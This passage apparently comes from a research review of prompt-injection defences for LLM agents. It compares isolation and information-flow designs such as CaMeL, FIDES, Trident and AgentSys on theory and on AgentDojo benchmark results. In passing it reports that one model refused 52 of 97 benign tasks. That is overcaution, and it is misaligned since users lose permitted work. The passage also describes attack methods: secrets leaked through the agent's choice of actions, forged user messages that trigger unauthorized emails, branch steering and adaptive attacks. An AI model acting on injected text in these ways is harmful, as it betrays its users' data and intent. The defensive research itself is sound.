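Information can also leak without anyone copying it. Denning distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies or computes a value from some data, from implicit flows, in which the data determines whether an operation happens. In her example, *b* starts with a value other than zero and the program runs "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0". Anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero, even if the program never changed *b*. CaMeL's interpreter did not detect a leak of this kind in the bank-balance example. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes an implicit flow in an agent that follows a rule to run a certain tool if an email mentions "urgent". The email determines whether the tool runs, but the tool call need not contain any of the email's words.

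FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed this property in *Explicit Secrecy* in 2016 to define what taint tracking (following marked data through a program) protects. The test is to record the steps an agent takes in one run, then replay exactly the same steps with different secret data and the same public data. An observer who sees only public data must see the same result. In symbols, if *g* is the combined effect of the recorded steps on the stored data, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must have the same public part whenever *d*₁ and *d*₂ do.

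Because the steps stay fixed, the definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a confidential medical result and, if it is positive, cancel Saturday's football match. Reading the result makes the context secret but leaves it trusted. Under the tested policies, cancelling an event requires only a trusted context, so the agent may do it. The cancellation contains nothing from the medical record, but a teammate who knows about the request can tell whether the result was positive by whether the match is cancelled. The guarantee also doesn't cover what timing and the size of network messages can reveal.

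Non-interference is a stronger property that rules out such inferences. It requires an agent's public effects, including its visible tool calls, to stay the same if the agent is run from the start with different secrets. Costa and colleagues argue that for an agent like theirs, this would essentially require banning every call that might have a public effect after any call that might read a secret. The model's next choice could depend on anything it has read, and the software can't prove that it didn't. An agent that had looked at the user's private calendar could not then search a public flight website, even if the search contained only dates the user had typed.

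Experience with ordinary software gives some support for accepting the weaker guarantee. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of methods between taint tracking and full information-flow control that trade off catching every leak against letting harmless programs run. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied JavaScript code and found lightweight taint tracking sufficient for most of the security problems they examined, although some privacy-related code needed more. They found no evidence that tracking the most hidden implicit flows revealed problems that simpler methods missed. Agents may be a harder case, because an attacker could hijack a model with planted text and have it reveal a secret through its choice of actions, for example by loading one of two web pages for each bit. Whether that works depends on which calls the policy leaves unchecked.

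Garby and colleagues show that an agent can satisfy non-interference and still be useful if it can work in more than one context. In their language, a program can copy a conversation, let the model read secret or untrusted data in the copy, and then discard the copy. The returned value keeps its label, and the main conversation remains clean. The interpreter also blocks implicit flows into a conversation. In one example, a program tells the model that *x* is false, then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true. The interpreter refuses to send the second message, because anyone who later asked the model for *x* would learn the secret.

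Their agent also has to correct faulty programs without letting error messages leak data. It first tests each program on artificial data and accesses the real accounts only once the program works. With all checks on and no attacker, it completed 36 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, compared with 32 for CaMeL with its policies off. The difference is well within the margin of error for 16 tasks run three times each.

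That result depends partly on endorsement, here meaning that the planner marks certain untrusted values as trusted before it reads any outside data. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value cannot release a secret, but it gives up protection against false data. The tasks that needed endorsement involved acting on the contents of a file, so they show that strict rules about trust can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. They provide little evidence about Costa and colleagues' objection, which concerns secrecy.

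Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, two attacks succeeded, both on the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. With endorsement off, the interpreter blocks that attack but also blocks the genuine payment.

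## Theory: which tasks an isolated agent can complete

In Garby and colleagues' tests, no model, however capable, could have made the genuine payment with endorsement off. Costa and colleagues define the difference between tasks that a design rules out and tasks that it allows but the model gets wrong.

### Data independence and realizability

Costa and colleagues define a task as *t* = (*q*, *T*, *D*), where *q* is the user's request, *T* is the list of tools and *D* is the set of states the user's data might be in at the start. One state *d* might be a mailbox with three particular emails in it. Write ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) for the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state *d*. A sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply, and leaves out the agent's queries to its own model. The task is data-independent if

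⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over every *d* in *D*.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final reply, solves it whatever the user's data contains. The agent could choose that sequence and reply before opening any email. If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent.

Costa and colleagues class forwarding an email as data-independent, although the call contains the email's text, which differs from one mailbox to the next. Their definition must therefore count two calls as the same when they refer to the same variable, whatever its value. Read literally, the definition would make almost every task data-dependent.

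A planner realizes a task under a given model if, for every *d* in *D*,

Loop\*(σ₀, *d*, *q*) ∈ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*).

Loop\* is the sequence of actions the agent takes when the planner starts from its initial state σ₀ with data *d* and request *q*. The condition requires the agent to solve the task in every state the data might be in, not just for most mailboxes.

To study a planner's design separately from its model, Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether the planner could complete the task with some possible model. If it couldn't, better models won't help. A planner that passes this test may still do badly in practice because real models confuse variable names or make unnecessary calls, but those failures should become rarer as models improve.

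A task includes its tools, so the same request can be data-dependent with one set of tools and data-independent with another. Suppose a calendar tool had an option to create an event only if a given email asks for a meeting. One fixed call would then work for every mailbox. The email would affect the result as much as before, but it would do so inside the tool, where the planner doesn't see it.

### Four requests

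Costa and colleagues judge their planners by an informal policy that a tool call is safe if the model chose it using only inputs from trusted sources. The table applies this policy to their three examples and to a fourth request on which every planner fails. "Constrained queries" are questions that FIDES sends to the quarantined model. Each has a fixed set of possible answers, and the planner may read the answer.

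| Request | Planner reads everything | Planner sees only variable names | Variables and a quarantined model | Constrained queries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails | Breaks the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise three emails | Breaks the policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | Breaks the policy | No | No | Only under a looser policy |
| Do what the to-do list in this email says | Breaks the policy | No | No | Only for actions listed in advance, under a looser policy |

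An ordinary planner needs two calls to forward the top three emails to someone on Slack, one to read them and one to send them. It makes the second call with strangers' emails in its context, which breaks the policy even if the emails are harmless. A planner that sees only variable names makes the same two calls without the emails entering its context.

Some model must read the emails to summarize them. If the planner reads them itself, it breaks the policy as soon as it sends the summary. A quarantined model can instead write the summary into a new variable, which the planner sends without reading. A hostile email can still make that model return an empty summary. The policy allows this because it governs which call the planner makes, not what the message contains.

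The meeting request is data-dependent because whether it requires an event depends on what the mailbox contains. A planner that cannot see the quarantined model's answer cannot decide whether to create the event or stop. A constrained query can give the planner the one bit it needs, but only if the policy is relaxed to accept an untrusted "true" or "false".

Suppose the user says "do what the to-do list in this email says". The planner could give the quarantined model a menu of actions. Costa and colleagues suggest one with options for scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. This works if the menu includes every item on the list. To realize the task in every state, the menu would have to cover everything a list might ask for, with every possible recipient, file and amount, which would let the email's author choose what the agent does.

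A more capable planner would not help. Suppose one version of the email says to book a room and another says to send the budget to an outside address. An agent that completes the task does whichever the email says, so anyone who can write the email can choose the action. Only a separate limit, such as a company rule against sending budgets outside, can stop the attacker, but that rule also prevents the agent from completing some genuine lists.

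People who build isolation designs concede the point. *Trident* acknowledges that for "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always tell the user's intent from an attacker's. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes its program before it sees the live site. The paper excludes requests to do whatever the boss's email says. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that works through a computer's screen and asks the user to be more specific when told to "follow the instructions on screen".

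The limit applies only to lists an outsider could have written. If the user keeps a to-do list that nobody else can edit, software can label it trusted and the planner can read it like any other request. *Trident* lets an administrator declare whole sources, such as the user's own calendar, trusted. A boss's emails are harder to classify because a genuine boss may forward a stranger's text, as Dana did with the March invoice.

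The share of tasks that are data-dependent varies between benchmarks. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand and found 20 that were data-dependent, making up 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of travel, 44% of banking and 43% of Slack. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES deliberately blocks.

Chow and colleagues use a narrower category, "replan-needed", for tasks in which untrusted content has to supply the operations. The meeting request falls outside it because a program can include the branch in advance. They cite an analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, which found no replan-needed tasks. Ordinary code could handle 81% of the tasks, and the other 19% needed a model only to interpret text. The analysis assumed that every site offers a complete, trusted interface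 for programs, but few do. Benchmark designers also need tasks with checkable results, so they have reason to avoid requests as open-ended as the to-do list.

### Claims that might be true

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reach a related limit using contextual integrity. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it may pass, such as consent. They apply the same five parameters to an agent's actions.

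An attacker can lie about any of the five parameters. A forged quotation from the user gives a false sender, and an invented company policy supplies a false condition. Such claims would justify the action if they were true, so a defender who ignores all of them also ignores the true ones. Even when all five parameters are correct, they don't determine whether the action is right. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could make the same claim falsely.

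In an appendix, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a version of this for pairs of situations. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which an action is appropriate, and *w*⁻ one in which it is inappropriate but an attacker has faked the same appearance. The agent has checked everything it can, and it observes exactly the same things in both. It must therefore act with the same probability *p* in both, which gives

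P(act in *w*⁻) + P(refuse in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

A forged request for a travel refund can look identical to one that the department head approved. If an agent pays 90% of the requests that look like this, it pays 90% of the forgeries and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. Whatever percentage it pays, the two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

The algebra is trivial, but the theorem doesn't establish that such pairs of situations exist, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state. If the agent can look up the approval in a system that only the department head can write to, the two situations no longer look alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect pairs to remain because attackers can invent claims that no available check covers. Seip and colleagues give a believable example in which a user asks the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, and the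 only information about that condition is in the seller's description.

Some designs never let content authorize an action. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a strict version of this rule, in which outside data may fill in a detail that the user's request left open but may not add an action, widen its target or increase the number of calls. For an action that only the content asks for, *p* is zero, so the agent carries out no such request, forged or genuine. The theorem still holds, but the agent's only errors are the genuine requests it doesn't carry out. The argument therefore shows that these designs make the agent less useful, but not that they are insecure.

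The security problem returns when content supplies a detail of the action, such as an address. In the March invoice example, the accountant's address and the stranger's carried the same tags, although a careful reader might have noticed that one of them came from a forwarded message. Tag-based rules therefore leave more pairs indistinguishable than a reader would, although an attacker can't use persuasion to get a bad decision from them. Forwarding three emails to a colleague who is allowed to read them creates no such pairs, because the action is appropriate whatever the emails contain.

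Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested only systems that judge content. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause, which in one version claims that the assistant already has permission to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then let an attacking model revise its emails after each failure, which got an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user.

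In those scenarios, the user had authorized only reading tasks, such as writing a summary. An isolated planner would have written a plan with no sending step, and the forged message could not have added one. The experiments therefore give a good reason to distrust a model's judgement of content, but they don't measure how many genuine approvals an isolated agent would miss.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a security standard that allows for risks inherent in the task. Dongol argues that non-interference is too strong because a useful agent lets untrusted content influence it and may disclose the user's data by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime checks but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent has all the same leaks.

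One way to meet this standard is to permanently withdraw every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this meets the standard, using the proof assistant Isabelle and assuming that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The rule severely limits a planner that reads everything. If sending messages is one of the withdrawn tools, the planner can't forward three emails, because it has to read them first.

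### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove an impossibility theorem about wrappers, functions that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let *X* be the space of prompts, let *f*(*x*) measure how unsafe the model's behaviour is on prompt *x*, and count a prompt as safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold τ. The theorem assumes that:

- *X* is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and Hausdorff, meaning that any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap;
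- *f* is continuous, so a small change to the prompt changes the score only slightly;
- some prompts score below τ and some score above it.

Under these assumptions, no continuous wrapper *D*: *X* → *X* can both preserve utility and be complete. A wrapper preserves utility if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ. It is complete if every prompt it outputs is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

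For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof works the same way. The points that a continuous function leaves unchanged form a closed set, but in a connected space the safe region is not closed. The unchanged points, which include the whole safe region, must therefore also include a point on its edge.

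A discontinuous defence can escape this limit. Bhatt and colleagues give the counterexample of a defence that leaves every number below 0.5 alone and replaces all the others with 0. It is complete and changes no safe prompt. In practice it would be a filter that discards every prompt scoring 0.5 or higher, although a real filter has to estimate the score and will sometimes get it wrong.

The connectedness assumption also fits real prompts poorly, because they are strings of separate symbols. Bhatt and colleagues extend the scores of observed prompts to a continuous surface, but the point where the wrapper fails may not correspond to any text a person could type. Their theorem for finite sets avoids this problem, but it implies only that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must turn two different prompts into the same one. This does little harm if one of them was an attack.

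Even where the main theorem applies, it guarantees a failure only exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be harmless. A stronger result shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises steeply enough near the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on a grid of prompts with 66 unsafe cells. A discontinuous defence that could move a prompt up to eight steps across the grid left none of those cells unsafe.

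The theorem does not cover safety training, changes to the architecture, blocklists and classifiers that reject prompts outright, filters on the model's output, human review, or systems of several components that may refuse an input. It does not apply to CaMeL or FIDES either, both because they hide data from the planner and because they refuse tool calls. The score *f* also depends only on the prompt, whereas "send the budget to Bob" can be a proper request from the user or an attack from a stranger. The theorem is a reason not to rely on smoothly rewriting prompts, but it has no bearing on how much usefulness an agent loses through isolation.

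### Letting some influence through

If untrusted content must sometimes affect what an agent does, a designer can try to limit its influence. *Trident* quantifies that influence. Its planner learns about untrusted text only through answers from a fixed set, and software counts the capacity of each answer, in bits, against a budget β. A failed query or a refused call also gives the planner information, so the software counts those events against a second budget, σ. With the trusted inputs and all randomness fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, which means only one sequence is possible when both budgets are zero. Lean has checked the proof, which doesn't rely on any model behaving well.

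In the main example, Jane, the user's manager, forwards an email from a caterer after a team event. The user asks the agent to handle whatever the email requires, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. A plan fixed in advance can't finish this job, because the email determines what needs doing. In *Trident*, the planner gets a typed answer indicating that the email contains an invoice. A rule prepared beforehand permits one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, and the software takes the account number from the vendor's record, so an injected line with new bank details has no effect. The email could still direct the payment to the wrong one of the three vendors on file, or inflate the bill up to the cap, since no trusted record contains the amount.

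This works because the user fixed the sender, the event and the account. The budgets don't limit how harmful the worst permitted sequence is. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to make a planner take the branch an attacker wants.

A branching plan written in advance can handle the meeting request without showing the planner any answer. Xiang and colleagues object that a planner often can't foresee the branches. They describe a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service is crashing and fix it. The agent discovers that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in a log file nobody had mentioned. The log determines which code to read and change, and each fix changes what fails next. Baya can repair a failing program using restricted error reports, but it can't add an operation missing from the interface its developers prepared.

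Branch steering remains possible even if the plan covers everything, as Xiang and colleagues also point out. Chow and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. If a seller's text tricks Baya into buying a counterfeit, they don't count it as a breach, because the purchase was already in the plan.

The user can lift the restrictions by reading the to-do list and endorsing it. Software can then relabel the list as trusted, and the planner can work through it. The user acts as the check that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem allows, but only if the user can tell a genuine list from a forged one. The agent doesn't always need an endorsement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* gives the example of a user who wants a summary of one day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. The agent works out that neither task will need a restricted tool after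 it has read the data, so it reads the untrusted text without asking for an endorsement.

Seip and colleagues automate some of the vouching. In their example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends `termcolor`. A component that never sees the recommendation works out the expected answer from trusted sources, and ordinary software compares that answer with the recommendation. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't use it to get a package of their choice approved. Asking a second model whether the recommendation is right would be weaker, since an attacker could include an argument for the malicious value in the value itself. The method needs an independent source, so it couldn't approve the address of an accountant the user has never dealt with. Garby and colleagues sketch two restricted forms of endorsement for the programs their agent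 writes, but don't prove what the restrictions achieve.

Xiang and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that some security decisions will still need a model or a person. For example, an agent that finds a billing service has moved may propose replacing the old web address with a new one. A fixed rule can compare the two addresses but can't judge whether the new one serves the task or brings in a risky source of data. They would let a model judge, but show it only a structured record of the proposed change, not the raw web page. They would also have models write narrow checks for ordinary software to run, such as confirming that a revenue figure comes from the right cell of a table and contains only digits and punctuation.

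People would decide questions that even a perfect model can't answer with certainty. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, for example, the model can't be sure which emails that user considers urgent. Similarly, a bug report may include instructions to download and run a stranger's script to reproduce the fault, and whether that is acceptable depends on the developer or the company.

Xiang and colleagues accept that this gives up a complete formal guarantee. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who may fall for a good phishing email but won't obey an absurd instruction from a stranger. They aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones difficult, but offer no experiments to show that their arrangement would do so. The structured record is also a weak point, because the new web address in it may itself have come from an attacker's page. *Trident* prevents this by never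 showing the planner's proposals to the model that writes the rules. If the caterer makes a reasonable request that the rules don't cover, the agent has to ask the user.

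## Experiments on tasks that can be planned in advance

Costa and colleagues count only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, so an isolated agent with a perfect model could complete about 79% of the benchmark. This makes AgentDojo a favourable test of isolation, and much of the evidence that security reduces usefulness only slightly comes from it. Even so, the published results range from no loss of usefulness to a loss of more than half, depending heavily on the model, whether the researchers switched on the security policies, and what they compared the secured agent with.

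### CaMeL's seven points

The claim that security causes only a small loss of usefulness starts with CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL therefore solved seven percentage points fewer tasks, or about 92% as many as the undefended agent. Failures rose from 16 to 23 in every hundred tasks.

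Narisetty and colleagues list both scores as measured under attack, with OpenAI's o3 model. If that is right, the seven points may understate the loss of benign utility, because attacks also stop an undefended agent from finishing its work. Costa and colleagues' results for FIDES show how large this effect can be. With GPT-4o, their undefended agent averaged 84% without attacks and 72% under attack, while FIDES with its policies on averaged about 50% in both conditions. FIDES therefore lowered the average by about 34 points without attacks and about 22 points under attack.

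Other groups have obtained much lower scores from CaMeL. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran its published code with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The system completed 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defense, a retention of 47%. A weak model probably struggles to write a whole program before seeing any data. But model quality can't be the only reason for low scores, since CaMeL's policies also stopped many of Garby and colleagues' banking runs with GPT-5.2. These results don't contradict the 77%, but they suggest that the 92% reflects one good combination of model and test rather than a property of the design.

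### FIDES against two baselines

Costa and colleagues ran each planner five times on AgentDojo's tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks. The ordinary planner reads everything, and with policies off it is the undefended agent.

| Setting | Ordinary planner, policies off | Ordinary planner, policies on | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on | FIDES's retention, policies on |
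|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 79% |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 59% |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 53% |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 51% |
| Unweighted mean | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 59% |

When each setting counts equally, the secured agent scores 34 points lower than the undefended agent and retains 59% of its performance. When each task counts equally, it retains 63%, completing about 50 of the 97 tasks while the undefended agent completes 79. The figure is higher because FIDES does best in Workspace, the setting with the most tasks.

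Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest, and their headline findings are milder than these numbers. They report that FIDES with GPT-4o completes "8 % more tasks on average than a basic planner". That is the difference in percentage points between 50.0 and 41.9, so the baseline is the basic planner after the policies have blocked much of its work. The comparison is useful to a company that has decided to enforce the policies and wants to know which planner completes the most tasks under them, but it doesn't measure what the company gives up by enforcing them.

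The FIDES paper also reports that, with policy checks off, hiding and revealing data lowers utility by only 6.3%. Its tables show that this figure is for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, whose average utility falls from 84.0% to 77.6%. GPT-4o loses 23.7 points in the same comparison. Neither figure describes a secure agent, because with the policies off, nothing stops the planner from opening untrusted data and continuing with the task. In that setup, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with GPT-4o, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. With the policies on, o1 averages 60.8%, 23 points below the undefended agent.

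GPT-4o lost 34 points in total, 23.7 from working with hidden data and 10.6 from the policies. Travel is unusual because many of its tasks use tools that the policies permit even after the planner has read untrusted text, provided that nobody receives data they aren't allowed to see. The policies therefore didn't reduce the ordinary planner's performance there, and FIDES made the tasks harder for the model by hiding hotel reviews and similar text from it.

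The labels in this test also depended on knowing the attacks in advance. Costa and colleagues treated a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and as trusted otherwise. This gave them the clear baseline they wanted, but a company labelling its own data can't know where the attacks will arrive. If it labels more fields untrusted to be safe, the agent will probably complete fewer tasks, but an attack can come through any field it overlooks.

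### Blocked by policy or failed by the model

FIDES fails many banking tasks by design because the tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment or update the user's details. A better model would also fail these tasks unless it guessed.

GPT-4o's mistakes caused other failures. In one Slack task, the planner requested a list of all channels although the user had already named the channel. Outsiders can influence channel names, so the list made the context untrusted for no benefit. In other tasks, the planner used the wrong variable name or didn't use the quarantined model, which it had used correctly elsewhere.

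Most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o seem to have come from the model, although Costa and colleagues write that most were intended. With policies on, FIDES failed about 47 of the 97 tasks, only 20 of which are data-dependent by their own classification. Their policies should allow every data-independent task, so the model must have caused at least 27 of the failures, even if a policy sometimes triggered the final refusal. GPT-4o also failed about 18 tasks with no defence.

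A perfect model that completed every data-independent task and nothing else would score 95% in workspace, 90% in travel, 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. GPT-4o with FIDES scored 59%, 41%, 52.5% and 48% respectively. In banking and Slack it was already close to the design's maximum, so most of the loss there will remain unless someone relaxes the policies or endorses the data. In workspace and travel a better model could score much higher, and o1 did raise the travel score to 68%.

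### AgentSys, ELBA and teams of CaMeL agents

Wen and colleagues report no loss with their design, AgentSys. It gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent. The main agent specifies beforehand which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address, and the worker returns only a structured reply. The worker may call more tools to find the answer, but a separate model must approve any call that could change something. That model receives the user's request and the list of calls so far, but not the tool results. If it rejects a call, another model deletes anything in the tool result that resembles an instruction, and the worker tries again.

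This isolation is looser than CaMeL's. Software checks that the worker's reply is well formed, but a text field can still contain an attacker's words, and the main agent reads them. The approval step also depends on a model's judgement. In exchange, the agent can decide what to do next after seeing the data.

With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys raised benign utility from the undefended agent's 63.5% to 64.4% and cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain in utility to the main agent's shorter, cleaner context. However, both utility figures are unweighted means of the four settings. Converting each setting's percentage back into tasks gives 64 completed with AgentSys and 66 without it, because AgentSys did worse in workspace, the largest setting. It is fairer to say that AgentSys barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility.

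The result also varies by model. By the same unweighted measure, GPT-4o gained six points, while four other models lost between 2 and 12. GPT-5.1's usefulness fell from 84.8% to 74.9%, while its attack success rate, already low at 3.8%, fell to 0.3%.

When Wen and colleagues removed the approving model and the cleaning step, GPT-4o-mini's utility was 56.1% and its attack success rate was 2.2%. When they cleaned every tool result instead of waiting for a refusal, attack success fell to 0.2%, but utility also fell, to 50.9%, presumably because the cleaning deleted text the task needed. The good overall score depends on a model choosing when to intervene.

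Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA, their implementation of language-based agent control. The model writes its steps as short Haskell programs, and ELBA rejects a program before running it if its types show a forbidden kind of action. An information-flow library checks the rest at run time. The team compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four recent models. The table shows tasks completed with no attacker.

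| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

This comparison has no undefended agent, so it can't show how much utility each defense retains. It does isolate the effect of the policies, which cut ELBA's completed tasks across the four models from 64 to 37 out of 84, and CaMeL's from 61 to 20. With the policies on, ELBA leads by three to five tasks out of 21 with each model. A gap of that size is uncertain for any one model, but ELBA leads with all four. ELBA also completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL in the attacked runs. Slack is a hard setting for any design that plans ahead, and ELBA's advantage probably comes from letting sub-agents read something and then act within their reduced permissions.

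Peters-Gill and colleagues compared teams of CaMeL agents with the same teams without CaMeL, using five models. They set no data policies, so the utility loss they measured comes from planning before reading, not from blocked calls. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in every agent reduced utility by 21.6 points on average. Keeping instructions and data in separate channels between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points. Both losses were smaller for the two strongest models. These figures exclude 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, for instance because the requested sensor had no data.

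Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same pattern on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several agents. One of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5, refused 52 of the 97 tasks although no attack was present, perhaps because it recognised a test built around prompt injection. They therefore report its scores both with and without the refusals. If a secured agent refuses more often than an unsecured one because it recognises the test, the scores that include refusals will overstate how much the defence reduces utility.

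### Attacks written before the defence

AgentDojo's attacks often fail against recent models even without a defence. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, ELBA and CaMeL resisted all 105 combinations of a Slack task and an attack with every model, even with the policies off. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks on MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL. When no attack succeeds against the undefended agent, the benchmark can measure how much usefulness a defence takes away, but not how much security it adds.

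Zhou and colleagues got around this by assuming that the attacker already controlled part of the system. Whenever a sub-agent in ELBA received planted text, they replaced its instructions with that text, so it worked for the attacker from the start. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, while none of 2,940 attacked runs led to a violation with policies on. AgentDojo had scored some runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that no data had leaked. The secured agents completed 40% to 48% of the user's tasks in this test, compared with 67% to 76% with policies off.

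This is better evidence than another score of zero on the standard attacks, because it doesn't depend on a model's ability to resist a particular piece of text. The test still covers only the harmful goals in the benchmark's Slack setting, and only against the policies the researchers wrote for it.

Testing against an attacker who adapts is harder. Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that zero successful attacks in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. That limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the defence and rewrites the text. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve earlier defences that relied on training the model, changing its prompt or screening text. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but when other researchers designed attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than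 90% of the time against most of them.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran an adaptive test of Progent, a defence that leaves untrusted text in the planner's context and restricts what the agent may do. Before each tool call, software checks the call against rules that limit the agent to the privileges its task needs. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes and updates the rules, so an attacker might try to influence that model. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changes to the agent.

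Progent's developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and averaged three runs. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The lower success rate of the adaptive attack is mildly reassuring at best. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so the true adaptive rate can't really be lower than 4.2%. The lower measured rate means that the new attack was weaker, not that Progent does better against a well-informed attacker. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point from a weak model and a single attack template, and leave open what a computer-optimized attack would achieve.

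Wen and colleagues ran Progent themselves with GPT-4o-mini and measured an attack success rate of 7.2%, with benign utility almost unchanged at 63.4%. So Progent seems to reduce usefulness very little on these tasks, but how much it protects varies between tests.

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys against two somewhat stronger attacks, starting from a baseline attack success rate of 0.8%. An attack aimed at the worker's structured reply raised the rate to 1.4%. When a model revised its attacks after each failure, the rate reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. These rates are low, but an increase is what one would expect when an attacker can learn from failures, and the tests used only GPT-4o-mini.

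Confidence in the security of CaMeL and FIDES comes mainly from how the software works, not from results against the benchmark's attacks. Experiments can still reveal design mistakes, such as the leak between individually protected agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in theirs. But experiments can't establish that the policies forbid everything a user would object to.

The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo recorded three successes against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues read the runs and concluded that none was genuine. Across all their planners, they discounted calls that a policy had blocked, actions that their policies allow, and planted text that changed only the agent's reply, such as an enthusiastic recommendation to visit a place. Counting blocked calls as successes is clearly a scoring error, but a user who followed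 a planted recommendation might consider that attack successful.

### Tasks marked complete

The utility scores have a similar problem. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that sees only variable names, has no quarantined model and can't open anything untrusted. By their classification, it should have been unable to do any of the travel tasks, but with GPT-4o and policies off, it scored 43% on them. With policies on, it averaged 46% across the four settings, only four points below FIDES.

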